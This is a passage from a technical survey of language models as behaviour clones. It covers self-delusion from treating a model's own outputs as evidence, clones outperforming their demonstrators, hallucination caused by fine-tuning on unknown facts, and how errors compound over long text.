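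Ortega and colleagues explain the error with a distinction from the study of causation. Someone who *observes* an action learns about its causes, because the action depended on them. Someone who *intervenes*, by choosing the action without regard to those causes, learns nothing about them. For an action $a$ and a hidden cause $\theta$,

$$P(\theta\mid a)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta),\qquad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=P(\theta),$$

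where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an intervention. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records that omit what the expert knew. In those records the expert opens each box half the time, and a prize always follows. The clone therefore opens a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it opened. Half the time it gets the frog. Ortega and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion.

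The effects of an action are still evidence. If the user types the word $x_1$, the model generates $x_2$ and the user types $x_3$, the correct update is

$$P(\theta\mid x_1,\mathrm{do}(x_2),x_3)\propto P(\theta)\,P(x_1\mid\theta)\,P(x_3\mid\theta,x_1,x_2).$$

The clone's update has the extra factor $P(x_2\mid\theta,x_1)$, which treats the model's own word as if somebody who knew $\theta$ had chosen it. This factor cancelled in the chain-of-thought case because the assistant's policy did not depend on the user's intent. It does not cancel here because the clone learned from authors whose words depended on what they knew.

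In the example of the careful and careless authors, the mistake leaves average accuracy unchanged but widens the spread between runs. A wrong first answer makes the second less likely to be right and a right one makes it more likely, and overall the second answer is still right 60 per cent of the time. Over ten questions, half of the clone's runs average nine right answers and the other half average three, as in the corpus, whereas a model that ignored its own answers would average six in every run.

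The mistake does lower performance when the model has to learn from the results of its own actions. Ortega and colleagues simulate a choice between five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert picks the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the clone plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3, rather than any given other machine, is the best by three. But the clone also treats its own choice as evidence, and an expert would be six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it were the best. Together, these double the odds, so losing makes the clone more confident in the machine it chose. In three runs of 20 rounds, the clone settled on a wrong machine twice, and in one of those runs it played the same wrong machine 19 times and won five times. The version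 that treated its choices as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three of its runs. These six short runs only illustrate the effect, which the arithmetic above explains.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the guess is in the text, the clone continues as if it were true, because people who name a paper's author usually know who it is. This explains at least some hallucinations better than Liu and colleagues' appeal to a missing world model, because it follows from the cloning objective. A larger model or more of the same text would not remove the problem, since even a perfect clone would have it.

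The size of the error depends on how much the rest of the text reveals about the author. If the prompt has already raised the probability of a careful author to 99 per cent, a wrong answer from the model lowers the accuracy of its next answer from 89 to 86 per cent, rather than from 60 to 37.5 per cent. Ortega and colleagues make the general point that the two ways of updating nearly agree when the observations are informative about the hidden variable.

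In the two-player game, the player function records who wrote each token. This is the information needed to apply Ortega and colleagues' rule, which avoids the mistake by treating the model's tokens as interventions and the user's as observations. However, a pre-trained model has little chance of learning the rule, because documents do not mark which tokens the model will later have to produce itself. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) also cites earlier findings that some models can recognise their own text after post-training but base models cannot.

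Marking the tokens would not be enough either. As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act and then having the expert reveal what they would have done at that point. A recording cannot supply this. If the model departs from the recorded action, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and another recording that starts with the model's action may come from an expert who knew something different. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence would have this problem.

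Douglas and colleagues show that retraining a model on the results of its own actions also reduces delusion. They trained a small transformer on games in which experts open a padlock by setting 15 switches. The first ten switches had the same correct positions in every game, while the last five had random ones that only the experts knew. The model learned to predict that the lock would open once it had set the last five switches. Further training on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures, reduced its delusion, measured as a KL divergence, from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, because it still had no information about the correct positions of the last five switches.

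They also describe a related problem in which the hidden variable is how well the player will play later. In their card game, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds score 1, any sequence that starts with a heart scores 1 half the time, and everything else scores 0. The model learns from players who choose at random, and then has to act like a player who won. Two thirds of those winners started with a heart, so the model starts with a heart two thirds of the time, and its expected score in those games is one half. Starting with a diamond would be better, because the model would then copy the winners who started with a diamond, all of whom picked two more. In effect, the model chooses its first card as if a random player were going to choose the rest. Retraining the model on its own wins corrects this by doubling the odds of starting with a diamond each time, from 1:2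 to 1:1, then 2:1, and so on.

Whether such confusion explains errors in current chat models is less certain. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models performing long series of simple steps made more mistakes when their history contained their own mistakes. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped, but asking the model to check itself did not fully remove the effect. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that, as the theory predicts, the effect did not depend on model size, but that it disappeared when the models reasoned at length before answering. Developers train that kind of reasoning by reinforcement learning on the model's own output, and this training could have removed the effect. It is equally possible that a model relies less on its history when it recomputes each step.

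### Whether a clone can outperform its authors

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) gives the standard view that a cloned agent is not generally meant to outperform its expert. With many experts, whether the clone can do so depends on how it picks its answers. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word for a model that earns a higher expected reward than the best of the experts who produced its data. They first prove that plain sampling cannot achieve this if every expert is equally likely to have written each example. The clone's expected reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's. In the example above, the clone's first answer is right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a careful author's.

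Lowering the *temperature* changes this. Before sampling, the software raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales them to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near 0 makes the model almost always choose its most probable option. If errors are random slips, the right answer has a probability of 60 per cent on every question, so at a temperature near 0 the clone is almost always right and beats the careful authors. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the experts.

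A vote helps only if the errors are spread across different wrong answers. Once the text contains a wrong answer, the next answer has a 37.5 per cent chance of being right. If only one wrong answer is possible, it has a probability of 62.5 per cent, and a low temperature makes the clone wrong every time. If the errors divide evenly among four wrong answers, each has a probability of less than 16 per cent, and the right answer is still the most likely.

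Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where ratings measure skill. They trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the text of games from the website Lichess, using about a billion games from 2023. The training games were limited to players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. The models received moves and results but no board, rules or ratings. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data. At a temperature of 1 they did not exceed their limits, as the theorem predicts. The model with the limit of 1500 did not exceed its limit at any temperature.

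The gain came from a small number of positions. For the model with the limit of 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8 to 39.95 per cent on average, and by more than 5 percentage points in some positions. This is consistent with the idea that voting removes occasional blunders.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the failure at 1500 occurred because a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 does not play like a 2000 who makes random mistakes. They did find that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. But they compared only three datasets, which differ in skill as well as variety. Both successful models also reached only about 1500, which might simply be the highest rating a network of this size can reach by learning from lists of moves.

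Voting has limits that better data would not remove. Zhang and colleagues state that their results show that a model can remove errors, and are not evidence that it can find solutions beyond human experts. On questions of taste, voting just discards minority answers. Xu and colleagues call a model "agglomerative" if it gives all its probability to the answer that most people prefer. They attribute this to RLHF, but a low temperature has a similar effect. Voting also discards a good method if few authors use it, which is one reason to follow cloning with reinforcement learning. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) analysed a task in which worked solutions were rare in the data. It found that prediction alone needed extreme amounts of data or computation where adding reinforcement learning succeeded.

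A clone can outperform its authors even without a low temperature if people write mostly about what they know. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, drop the assumption that every expert is equally likely to have written any example. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's, and each writes 90 per cent of the text about their own field. On a test with equal numbers of legal and cryptographic questions, each expert scores 60 per cent. The clone gives the lawyer a weight of 0.9 on legal questions and the cryptographer the same weight on cryptographic ones, so it scores $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.3=0.84$. Abreu and colleagues prove that, for two experts $a$ and $b$, outperforming both requires

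$$\mathbb E_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0,$$

where $r_x(f_a)$ is the expected reward of expert $a$ on question $x$ and $g(a\mid x)$ is the probability that $a$ wrote the text about it. In words, the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who writes about it. The clone in this example matches the average answer in the corpus, which is much better than the average person who wrote it. Liu and colleagues' "average" assistant does not distinguish the two.

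Abreu and colleagues tested both effects by fine-tuning GPT-2 on paragraphs about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts with many false beliefs. When each of 100 experts had 20 per cent of the facts right and made errors independently, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to that of the experts. In the test of specialisation, each expert knew as little as 1 per cent of the facts. With enough experts, the model was almost always right, and it did better the more the experts kept to their own subjects. These tests also used temperature 0, so they do not show how much specialisation alone helps under plain sampling.

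Questions were much harder when no single expert could answer them and the model had to combine facts from two experts, such as who founded a company and where that person was born. A Llama model with a billion parameters answered 34 per cent correctly, against 20 per cent for a simple statistical shortcut. Rephrasing the training paragraphs raised the model's score to 37 per cent. When the model first wrote out the intermediate fact, it answered more than 60 per cent correctly, because each step was then a question that some expert in the data could answer.

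## Supervised fine-tuning as cloning an expert who knows more

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same objective as pre-training but applies it to text from demonstrators the developers choose. These demonstrators are paid writers or other language models, and developers usually train only on the assistant's side of the conversation. Liu and colleagues write the same formula for both stages, but they call the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ in pre-training and $\pi^*$, the usual symbol for an optimal policy, in SFT. Because the formula is the same, any claim that the SFT policy is optimal depends on the demonstrators.

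### Training on one player's tokens

Developers call it *masking* when the loss leaves out some of the tokens. In terms of the player function, the usual SFT loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_t m_t\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),\qquad m_t=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }P(s_t)=2,\\0&\text{if }P(s_t)=1.\end{cases}$$

In the "Who is Harry Potter?" example, the loss covers the thirteen tokens of the answer and excludes the six tokens of the question. Both counts include an end token, so the clone learns when an assistant stops but not when a user does. The question still matters because it is part of every state in which the assistant acts.

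Masking the user's tokens removes the user term from the log-probability of a conversation, so SFT clones only the assistant's policy, $\pi^2$. Masking still affects the assistant because the same network models both players, but the game alone is not enough to tell whether it makes the assistant better.

The usual reason for masking prompts, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that predicting them wastes training signal and can lead a model to memorise them. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a Polish model with both prompts and control tokens masked. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) instead proposes training on both prompts and responses, leaving out only the fixed tokens of the chat template.

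Experiments give some support to keeping the user's tokens in the loss. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) compared different weights for prompt and response tokens on five models and three datasets. A low-to-moderate prompt weight combined with a moderate-to-high response weight did best, and the resulting models were also better starting points for preference training. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), an eight-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 38.7 with masking and 39.4 without it, but this is one pair of runs and the gap is small enough to be chance.

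### How good the demonstrators are

Cloning only brings a model closer to its demonstrators, however good or bad they are. Suppose that each answer earns a reward between 0 and 1. Write $\pi_E$ for the demonstrators' policy and $J$ for expected reward. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

$$|J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E\,\|\,\hat\pi)},$$

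where the divergence compares whole answers and averages over prompts. If training reduces the divergence to 0.02 and the demonstrators earn 0.8 on average, the clone earns between 0.7 and 0.9. If the best possible policy earns 0.95, more data from the same demonstrators still moves the clone towards 0.8. (A low temperature can do better, as it did in chess.) Sun and van der Schaar point out that a learner with only a record to work from cannot try out behaviour that is missing from it.

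The bound is useful only if the divergence can become small, which requires a model that can reproduce the demonstrators' policy. Imitation theorists call such a policy *realisable*. If the demonstrators' answers depend on facts the model lacks, their policy is not realisable, and even perfect demonstrators can be the wrong ones to copy.

### Answering from someone else's memory

Suppose a user asks where a minor painter was born. The demonstrator writes the town from memory, but the clone has only a vague association from pre-training, which gives four towns probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. Suppose also that these probabilities are accurate, so the first town is right in 40 per cent of such cases. Let $z$ be the true town. As with a mixture of authors, the clone averages what the demonstrator would write for each possible $z$, weighted by $P(z\mid s)$. It therefore names each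 town with the probability it gives that town, always without hedging, as someone who remembered would. It is right with probability $0.4^2+0.3^2+0.2^2+0.1^2=0.3$. At a low temperature it always names the first town and is right 40 per cent of the time.

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and "I don't know" scores 0, the clone averages −0.4, or −0.2 at a low temperature. It would score higher by answering "I don't know", but the demonstrator had no reason to write that, so the clone gives it a probability of zero. The token probabilities still reflect the uncertainty, but the user sees only the text.

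Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, describes this as guessing the missing information and then acting as if one had observed it. The description is exact, because drawing a town from $P(z\mid s)$ and then writing what the demonstrator would have written for that town produces the clone's distribution. The problem extends beyond factual answers, because a clone asks for information only as often as its demonstrator did, even if it needs the information more. For example, a clone that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrator will use a calculator too rarely. A clone that knows more than its demonstrator will collect information it does not need.

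John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument in a talk at Berkeley on 19 April 2023 (date from Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). According to The Decoder, he compared a pre-trained network to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that operates on that graph. If the fine-tuning data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars* and the network already contains the answer, the model learns to output that answer. If they include a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and the network lacks the answer, training on the correct one, "Solo", teaches the model to make up a title.

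Goldberg (2023) wrote up the argument that month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* and limited it to questions that a model must answer from memory. The argument does not apply when the user supplies the text to summarise or asks for a story. He also applied it to models that developers train cheaply on ChatGPT's output. When that output contains facts that the new model lacks, the model learns to make facts up. It may also decline questions that it could have answered.

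Several readers of the note doubted that training would teach guessing if it updates the whole network, since the model could then store "Solo" as a fact like any other. Another reader pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, fine-tuned models hallucinated less than models that had also gone through RLHF, although a later reply noted that this held only for the largest size. The InstructGPT result is evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning reliably cures hallucination, but it does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar facts.

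### Hidden context in imitation theory

Imitation theorists treat the missing fact as a *context*, a variable that stays fixed during an episode and is visible to the demonstrator but not to the learner. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns when the recording has no sound, and provides an algorithm for deciding whether imitation is possible in such cases. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ask when a learner can eventually match the demonstrator as evidence about the context builds up.

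Their main example adapts Ortega and colleagues' five slot machines, in which one machine is correct and feedback is sometimes false. A clone that treated its own past choices as the demonstrator's sometimes repeated its first, random choice indefinitely. In one such setting, it chose correctly only one time in five after 2,000 rounds. A learner that treated its past choices as its own matched the demonstrator wherever the feedback carried any information.

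A better demonstrator can make the clone worse. Suppose the feedback is false 10 per cent of the time. A demonstrator who is right 90 per cent of the time chooses a given machine with probability 0.9 if it is the correct one and 0.025 if another one is, a ratio of 36. A report of failure should divide the odds that the chosen machine is correct by nine. But the clone also multiplies those odds by 36 because it chose that machine, so they quadruple after each failure. If the demonstrator is right only half the time, the ratio is 4 instead of 36, and a failure lowers the odds, as it should. Swamy and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments, where the clone succeeded under a wider range of feedback when the demonstrator erred more often.

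Their positive result applies to a chat assistant that can collect evidence during the conversation, for example from a search or the user's reply. Such an assistant could infer the context, provided its training covers its own behaviour as well as the demonstrator's. When the model has to name the painter's birthplace from memory, nothing after the question reveals the town. This corresponds to feedback that is false half the time, from which no method can learn. Training can still change whether the model answers "I don't know".

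### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model stores "Solo" or learns to guess. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions generated from Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?". They first measured what the model knew by putting each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples, each time taking its most probable answer and 16 sampled ones. They classed a fact as highly known if all ten of the most probable answers were right, maybe known if only some were, weakly known if only sampled answers were ever right, and unknown if none of the 170 answers was. About 36 per cent of the questions were unknown.

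They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. Some runs stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, and others continued for 50 passes. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point it had learned few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen.

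In a linear fit, accuracy fell by 0.83 percentage points for every tenth of the dataset made up of unknown facts the model had learned, and rose by 0.73 points for the same amount of known facts. The effects were smaller, at −0.30 and +0.32 points, on seven kinds of question that were not in the fine-tuning data.

Training on one category at a time shows where the accuracy went. The figures are percentages of test questions that the model answered correctly:

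| Facts used for fine-tuning | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, early stop | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After long training on unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to almost half of the questions it had reliably answered before. So the readers who expected the network to store "Solo" were partly right, but storing new facts this way made the model worse at recalling old ones. Highly known facts were the safest demonstrations, but training on maybe-known facts gave better accuracy on other maybe-known facts, at 70 per cent rather than 60. This suggests that fine-tuning can teach a model to make better use of what it half knows.

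These results fit the argument about private knowledge but do not prove it. Gekhman and colleagues infer that the model learned to produce answers without a basis in what it knew, and the effect on other kinds of question supports this inference. Another possible explanation is that new facts interfere with old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts, which would lower accuracy without any habit of guessing. Gekhman and colleagues cite more direct evidence for the argument. When a fine-tuned model is given a question it cannot answer, its response resembles the responses to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data.

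Later studies also found that fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of up to 80 per cent on questions similar to the training data, but the model retrieved nothing about newly introduced entities with uncommon names. To limit the damage to old knowledge, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses self-distillation, with a copy of the model from the first pass through the data as the teacher. Using an early copy makes sense because Gekhman and colleagues found that the harm comes late in training.

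It is uncertain how much of this happens in a commercial assistant. Gekhman and colleagues tested one model, using fine-tuning data that contained only short-answer questions, and most of the harm appeared only after far more passes over the data than the best-performing runs needed. They report that the developers of Llama 3 took care to match fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pre-training.

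### Demonstrating "I don't know"

If the trouble comes from demonstrating answers the model has not already learned, developers can change those answers. Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset in which half the facts were new to the model and replaced the answer to each question about those facts with "I don't know".

With early stopping, the model trained on the new labels answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. The model trained on the original labels answered every question and got 43.0 per cent right. As a share of all questions, relabelling cut right answers from 43.0 to 36.3 per cent and wrong ones from 57.0 to 22.4 per cent. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. Relabelling also kept accuracy from falling during long training. After 50 passes, the model trained on the new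 labels still got 61.8 per cent of the questions it answered right, while the other model's accuracy had fallen to 38.8 per cent.

In the painter example, relabelling replaces a demonstrator who remembers the town with one who writes "I don't know" whenever the model could not have named it. The clone can copy that policy to the extent that it can tell when it doesn't know the answer. For short factual questions, sampling the model's answers gives a usable estimate of what it knows. Goldberg's conclusion that truthful answers require reinforcement learning, because nobody knows what a model knows, is therefore too strong for these questions.

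The estimate takes a lot of compute, though. Gekhman and colleagues had to run the model more than 15 million times to classify their questions. The estimate also applies only to the model they measured. If developers train a second model on the same labels, it will decline some questions it could answer and make up answers to others, as Goldberg predicted for models trained to imitate ChatGPT.

Schulman proposed using cloning to teach a model how to express doubt or challenge a premise, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. Goldberg suggests a reward that is high for a right answer, fairly low for abstaining and strongly negative for a wrong answer. If these are 1, 0 and −4, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model has more than an 80 per cent chance of being right. Before reinforcement learning, the model would still need some demonstrations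 of "I don't know" so that it sometimes produces the phrase.

Both approaches are harder to apply to long answers. One paragraph can mix facts the model knows with facts it does not, so "I don't know" is the wrong label for the whole answer. Gekhman and colleagues leave open how to check such an answer against the model's knowledge.

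## Whether cloning errors grow with the length of the text

A cloned model trains on text that its demonstrators wrote, but when it generates text, it continues what it has written itself. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. If mistakes lead to further mistakes, cloning could work for a sentence but fail for a ten-page report.

### The classical argument

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the bound on the loss from cloning grows with the square of the horizon $H$, the number of decisions in an episode. Suppose every wrong action costs 1, and the clone departs from the demonstrator with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the demonstrator visits. The clone's own actions determine which states it reaches later, so one mistake can take it to a state the demonstrator never visited. The record has no examples from there,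 so training does nothing to limit the clone's error rate. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, and a mistake at step $t$ costs $H-t+1$. The expected cost is then at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon\,(H-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}.$$

If the mistakes cluster at the start of the episode, the total loss over the episode can be about twice as high, which gives the usual bound of $H^2\varepsilon$.

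Errors do grow this fast on some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a formula from an earlier example that fits a very simple model, which copies a yes-or-no symbol along a line and flips it one time in a hundred. In training, the model always receives the correct previous symbol, so its error rate is 1 per cent. In use, it copies its own output, so a flipped symbol stays wrong until another flip corrects it. On average, 0.5 of the first 10 symbols and 1.9 of the first 20 are wrong, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 if errors did not carry over. The growth eventually slows because later flips undo earlier ones.

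### LeCun's version

The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a simpler version of the argument popular. For a debate at New York University in March 2023, he prepared a slide with the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *Autoregressive* means that the model generates each token from the ones before it. If every token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

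$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n.$$

If the error rate is 1 per cent per token, the probability that all tokens in a 500-token text are correct is 0.7 per cent. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses this decay in probability as a half-life of roughly $\log 2/e$ tokens, where $e$ is the error rate. The half-life is about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1 per cent and 700 at 0.1 per cent.

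The algebra is right, so the disagreement is about the assumptions. LeCun himself stated the assumption that errors are independent, which PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes with the formula from his slides. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), he also called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Miranda adds that the formula needs a constant error rate and errors that the model can never repair.

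The assumption that errors are independent matters because real errors may cluster. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a 500-token answer contains five wrong tokens on average. The average is the same if one answer in twenty contains 100 wrong tokens and the other 95 per cent contain none.

The ability to recover from errors matters even more. Miranda suggests replacing the formula with a process in which the text can go off course and return. Suppose that at each token, text on course has a 1 per cent chance of leaving it, and text off course has a 10 per cent chance of returning. After 500 tokens, the probability of being on course is $0.1/(0.1+0.01)$, or about 91 per cent, and it is almost the same after 5,000. A commenter on *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a LessWrong forum post, makes the same point about written reasoning, where a model can write down a wrong estimate,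 correct it and still reach the right answer.

LeCun's wording allows a defence of the formula in which a token counts as an error only when no correct answer can follow it, so errors are unrecoverable by definition. But then a wrong intermediate sum is not an error if later text can still correct it, and an $e$ of 1 per cent looks far too high. How fast long answers fail depends on how small $e$ can get, which the formula does not give.

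### A bound without the horizon

Ross and Bagnell's bound and LeCun's formula both take the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead work out how close a clone gets to its demonstrator after training on $n$ demonstrations. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates the result for language models.

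Because log-probabilities add up, cloning token by token also maximises the likelihood of whole answers. Standard statistics then bounds how far the clone's distribution over whole answers lies from the demonstrator's. The measure is the squared Hellinger distance,

$$D_{\mathrm H}^2(P,Q)=\sum_y\Big(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)}\Big)^2,$$

which is 0 when the distributions agree and 2 when they do not overlap. Suppose training picks the best policy from a finite set $\Pi$ that contains the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the clone satisfies

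$$D_{\mathrm H}^2(\hat\pi,\pi_E)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The bound on $D_{\mathrm H}$ does not include the length of the answers. If each answer earns a total reward between 0 and 1, the clone's expected reward is at most $D_{\mathrm H}$ below the demonstrator's, so the bound on the lost reward does not depend on length either.

A deterministic demonstrator, who always gives the same answer to the same prompt, allows a stronger result. Let $p$ be the probability that the clone gives this answer. The squared distance for that prompt is $2-2\sqrt p$, and

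$$1-p=(1-\sqrt p)(1+\sqrt p)\le 2-2\sqrt p.$$

The clone can lose reward only when it gives a different answer, so its expected loss is at most $D_{\mathrm H}^2$ rather than $D_{\mathrm H}$.

For example, with 1,000 candidate policies, 2,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, the squared distance is at most 0.01, so the clone of a deterministic demonstrator loses at most 1 per cent of the maximum reward. For a stochastic demonstrator, the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 10 per cent, and reducing this to 1 per cent takes about 200,000 demonstrations. Some of this difference is unavoidable. If a demonstrator writes a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise, 2,000 examples determine the proportion only to within about one percentage point, and the clone's reward is uncertain by the same amount. Most human text is closer to the stochastic case, since people rarely answer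 a question twice in the same words.

The result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound because $\varepsilon$, the average error rate per token, can fall as the text gets longer. In the deterministic example, at most 1 per cent of the clone's answers differ from the demonstrator's, whether the answers are 50 or 500 tokens long, so $\varepsilon$ is at most about 0.02 per cent for the short answers and 0.002 per cent for the long ones. Longer demonstrations contain more tokens, so training has more chances to rule out a wrong policy.

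The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- One network must produce every token. With a separate choice among 1,000 networks at each of 500 positions, there would be $1000^{500}$ candidates, and the same guarantee would need almost 700,000 demonstrations.
- The total reward must be bounded. If every token can earn up to 1, the total can reach $H$, and the bound grows in proportion to $H$.
- The state must include everything the demonstrator used. Otherwise even a perfect clone can mistake its own text for evidence, as in Ortega and colleagues' slot machines.

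The numbers are also useless for real models. A network with eight billion 16-bit parameters has $2^{128{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so the finite bound becomes informative only after more than a hundred billion demonstrations. The theorem does establish that length alone does not make a clone fail.

### When the model cannot match the demonstrator

The remaining condition is realisability, meaning that $\Pi$ contains the demonstrator's policy. Rohatgi and colleagues study what happens when it does not. They compare the clone with the best policy in $\Pi$ by asking for the smallest factor $C$ that satisfies

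$$D_{\mathrm H}^2(\hat\pi,\pi_E)\le C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_{\mathrm H}^2(\pi,\pi_E)+\text{an error that vanishes as } n \text{ grows}.$$

For ordinary next-token prediction, $C$ can provably grow at least in proportion to $H$, even when no model in the class assigns extremely small probabilities. Without that restriction, $C$ can be infinite.

Suppose 99 per cent of the prompts a deterministic demonstrator answers are ordinary and 1 per cent are rare, and training must produce one of two imperfect models.

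| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each correct token, ordinary prompts | 100% | 98% |
| Probability of each correct token, rare prompts | 10% | 100% |
| Average loss per token | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Entirely correct answers, 10 tokens | 99% | 82% |
| Entirely correct answers, 500 tokens | 99% | 1% |

Training selects Model B because its average loss is lower. Model A fails completely on rare prompts, and every token of those failures adds to its loss, even though an answer that is already wrong cannot get any worse. Model B makes small errors on nearly every answer, which add little loss per token but make almost all the long answers wrong. More data would not help, since the averages already assume unlimited data.

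Rohatgi and colleagues show that a different estimator keeps $C$ constant however long the text is, but it requires solving a min-max problem, which is impractical. They also modify the usual loss so that $C$ grows no faster than roughly $H$, provided that training has access to the demonstrator's probabilities at every step. No objective that adds up a loss for each token can do substantially better in the worst case. For a simplified family of language models, they prove that $C$ increases with length under any efficient algorithm, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard.

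Real language models probably belong to the misspecified case. Rohatgi and colleagues give the examples of models too small to represent all the text on the internet and weak students trained to copy strong teachers. Another example is a model that lacks facts its demonstrator knows, such as the birthplaces of minor painters. However, these lower bounds are worst-case results. They prove that errors can grow with length for some demonstrators and model classes, but not that they do so for ordinary text.

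### Measurements on recent models

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* directly tests how accuracy changes over a long task. The models received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn they received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained both the dictionary and the procedure, so the task required no outside knowledge or planning.

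All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant error rate $e$, the chance of an error-free run drops to a half after

$$n_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-e)}$$

turns, which is 69 for an error rate of 1 per cent. To fail so early, Qwen3-32B must have averaged an error rate of at least 4.5 per cent, much higher than on its first turn. The measured accuracy of individual turns did fall as the task went on, so a constant error rate was the wrong assumption for these models, and in this case the truth was worse than LeCun's formula.

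Part of the reason is that models make more mistakes once their history contains some. The researchers isolated this effect by replacing the models' earlier answers with invented ones. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The effect follows from the classical argument, since a history full of wrong totals is unlike good demonstrations. It is also consistent with the model inferring from its own mistakes that the text's author is error-prone. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

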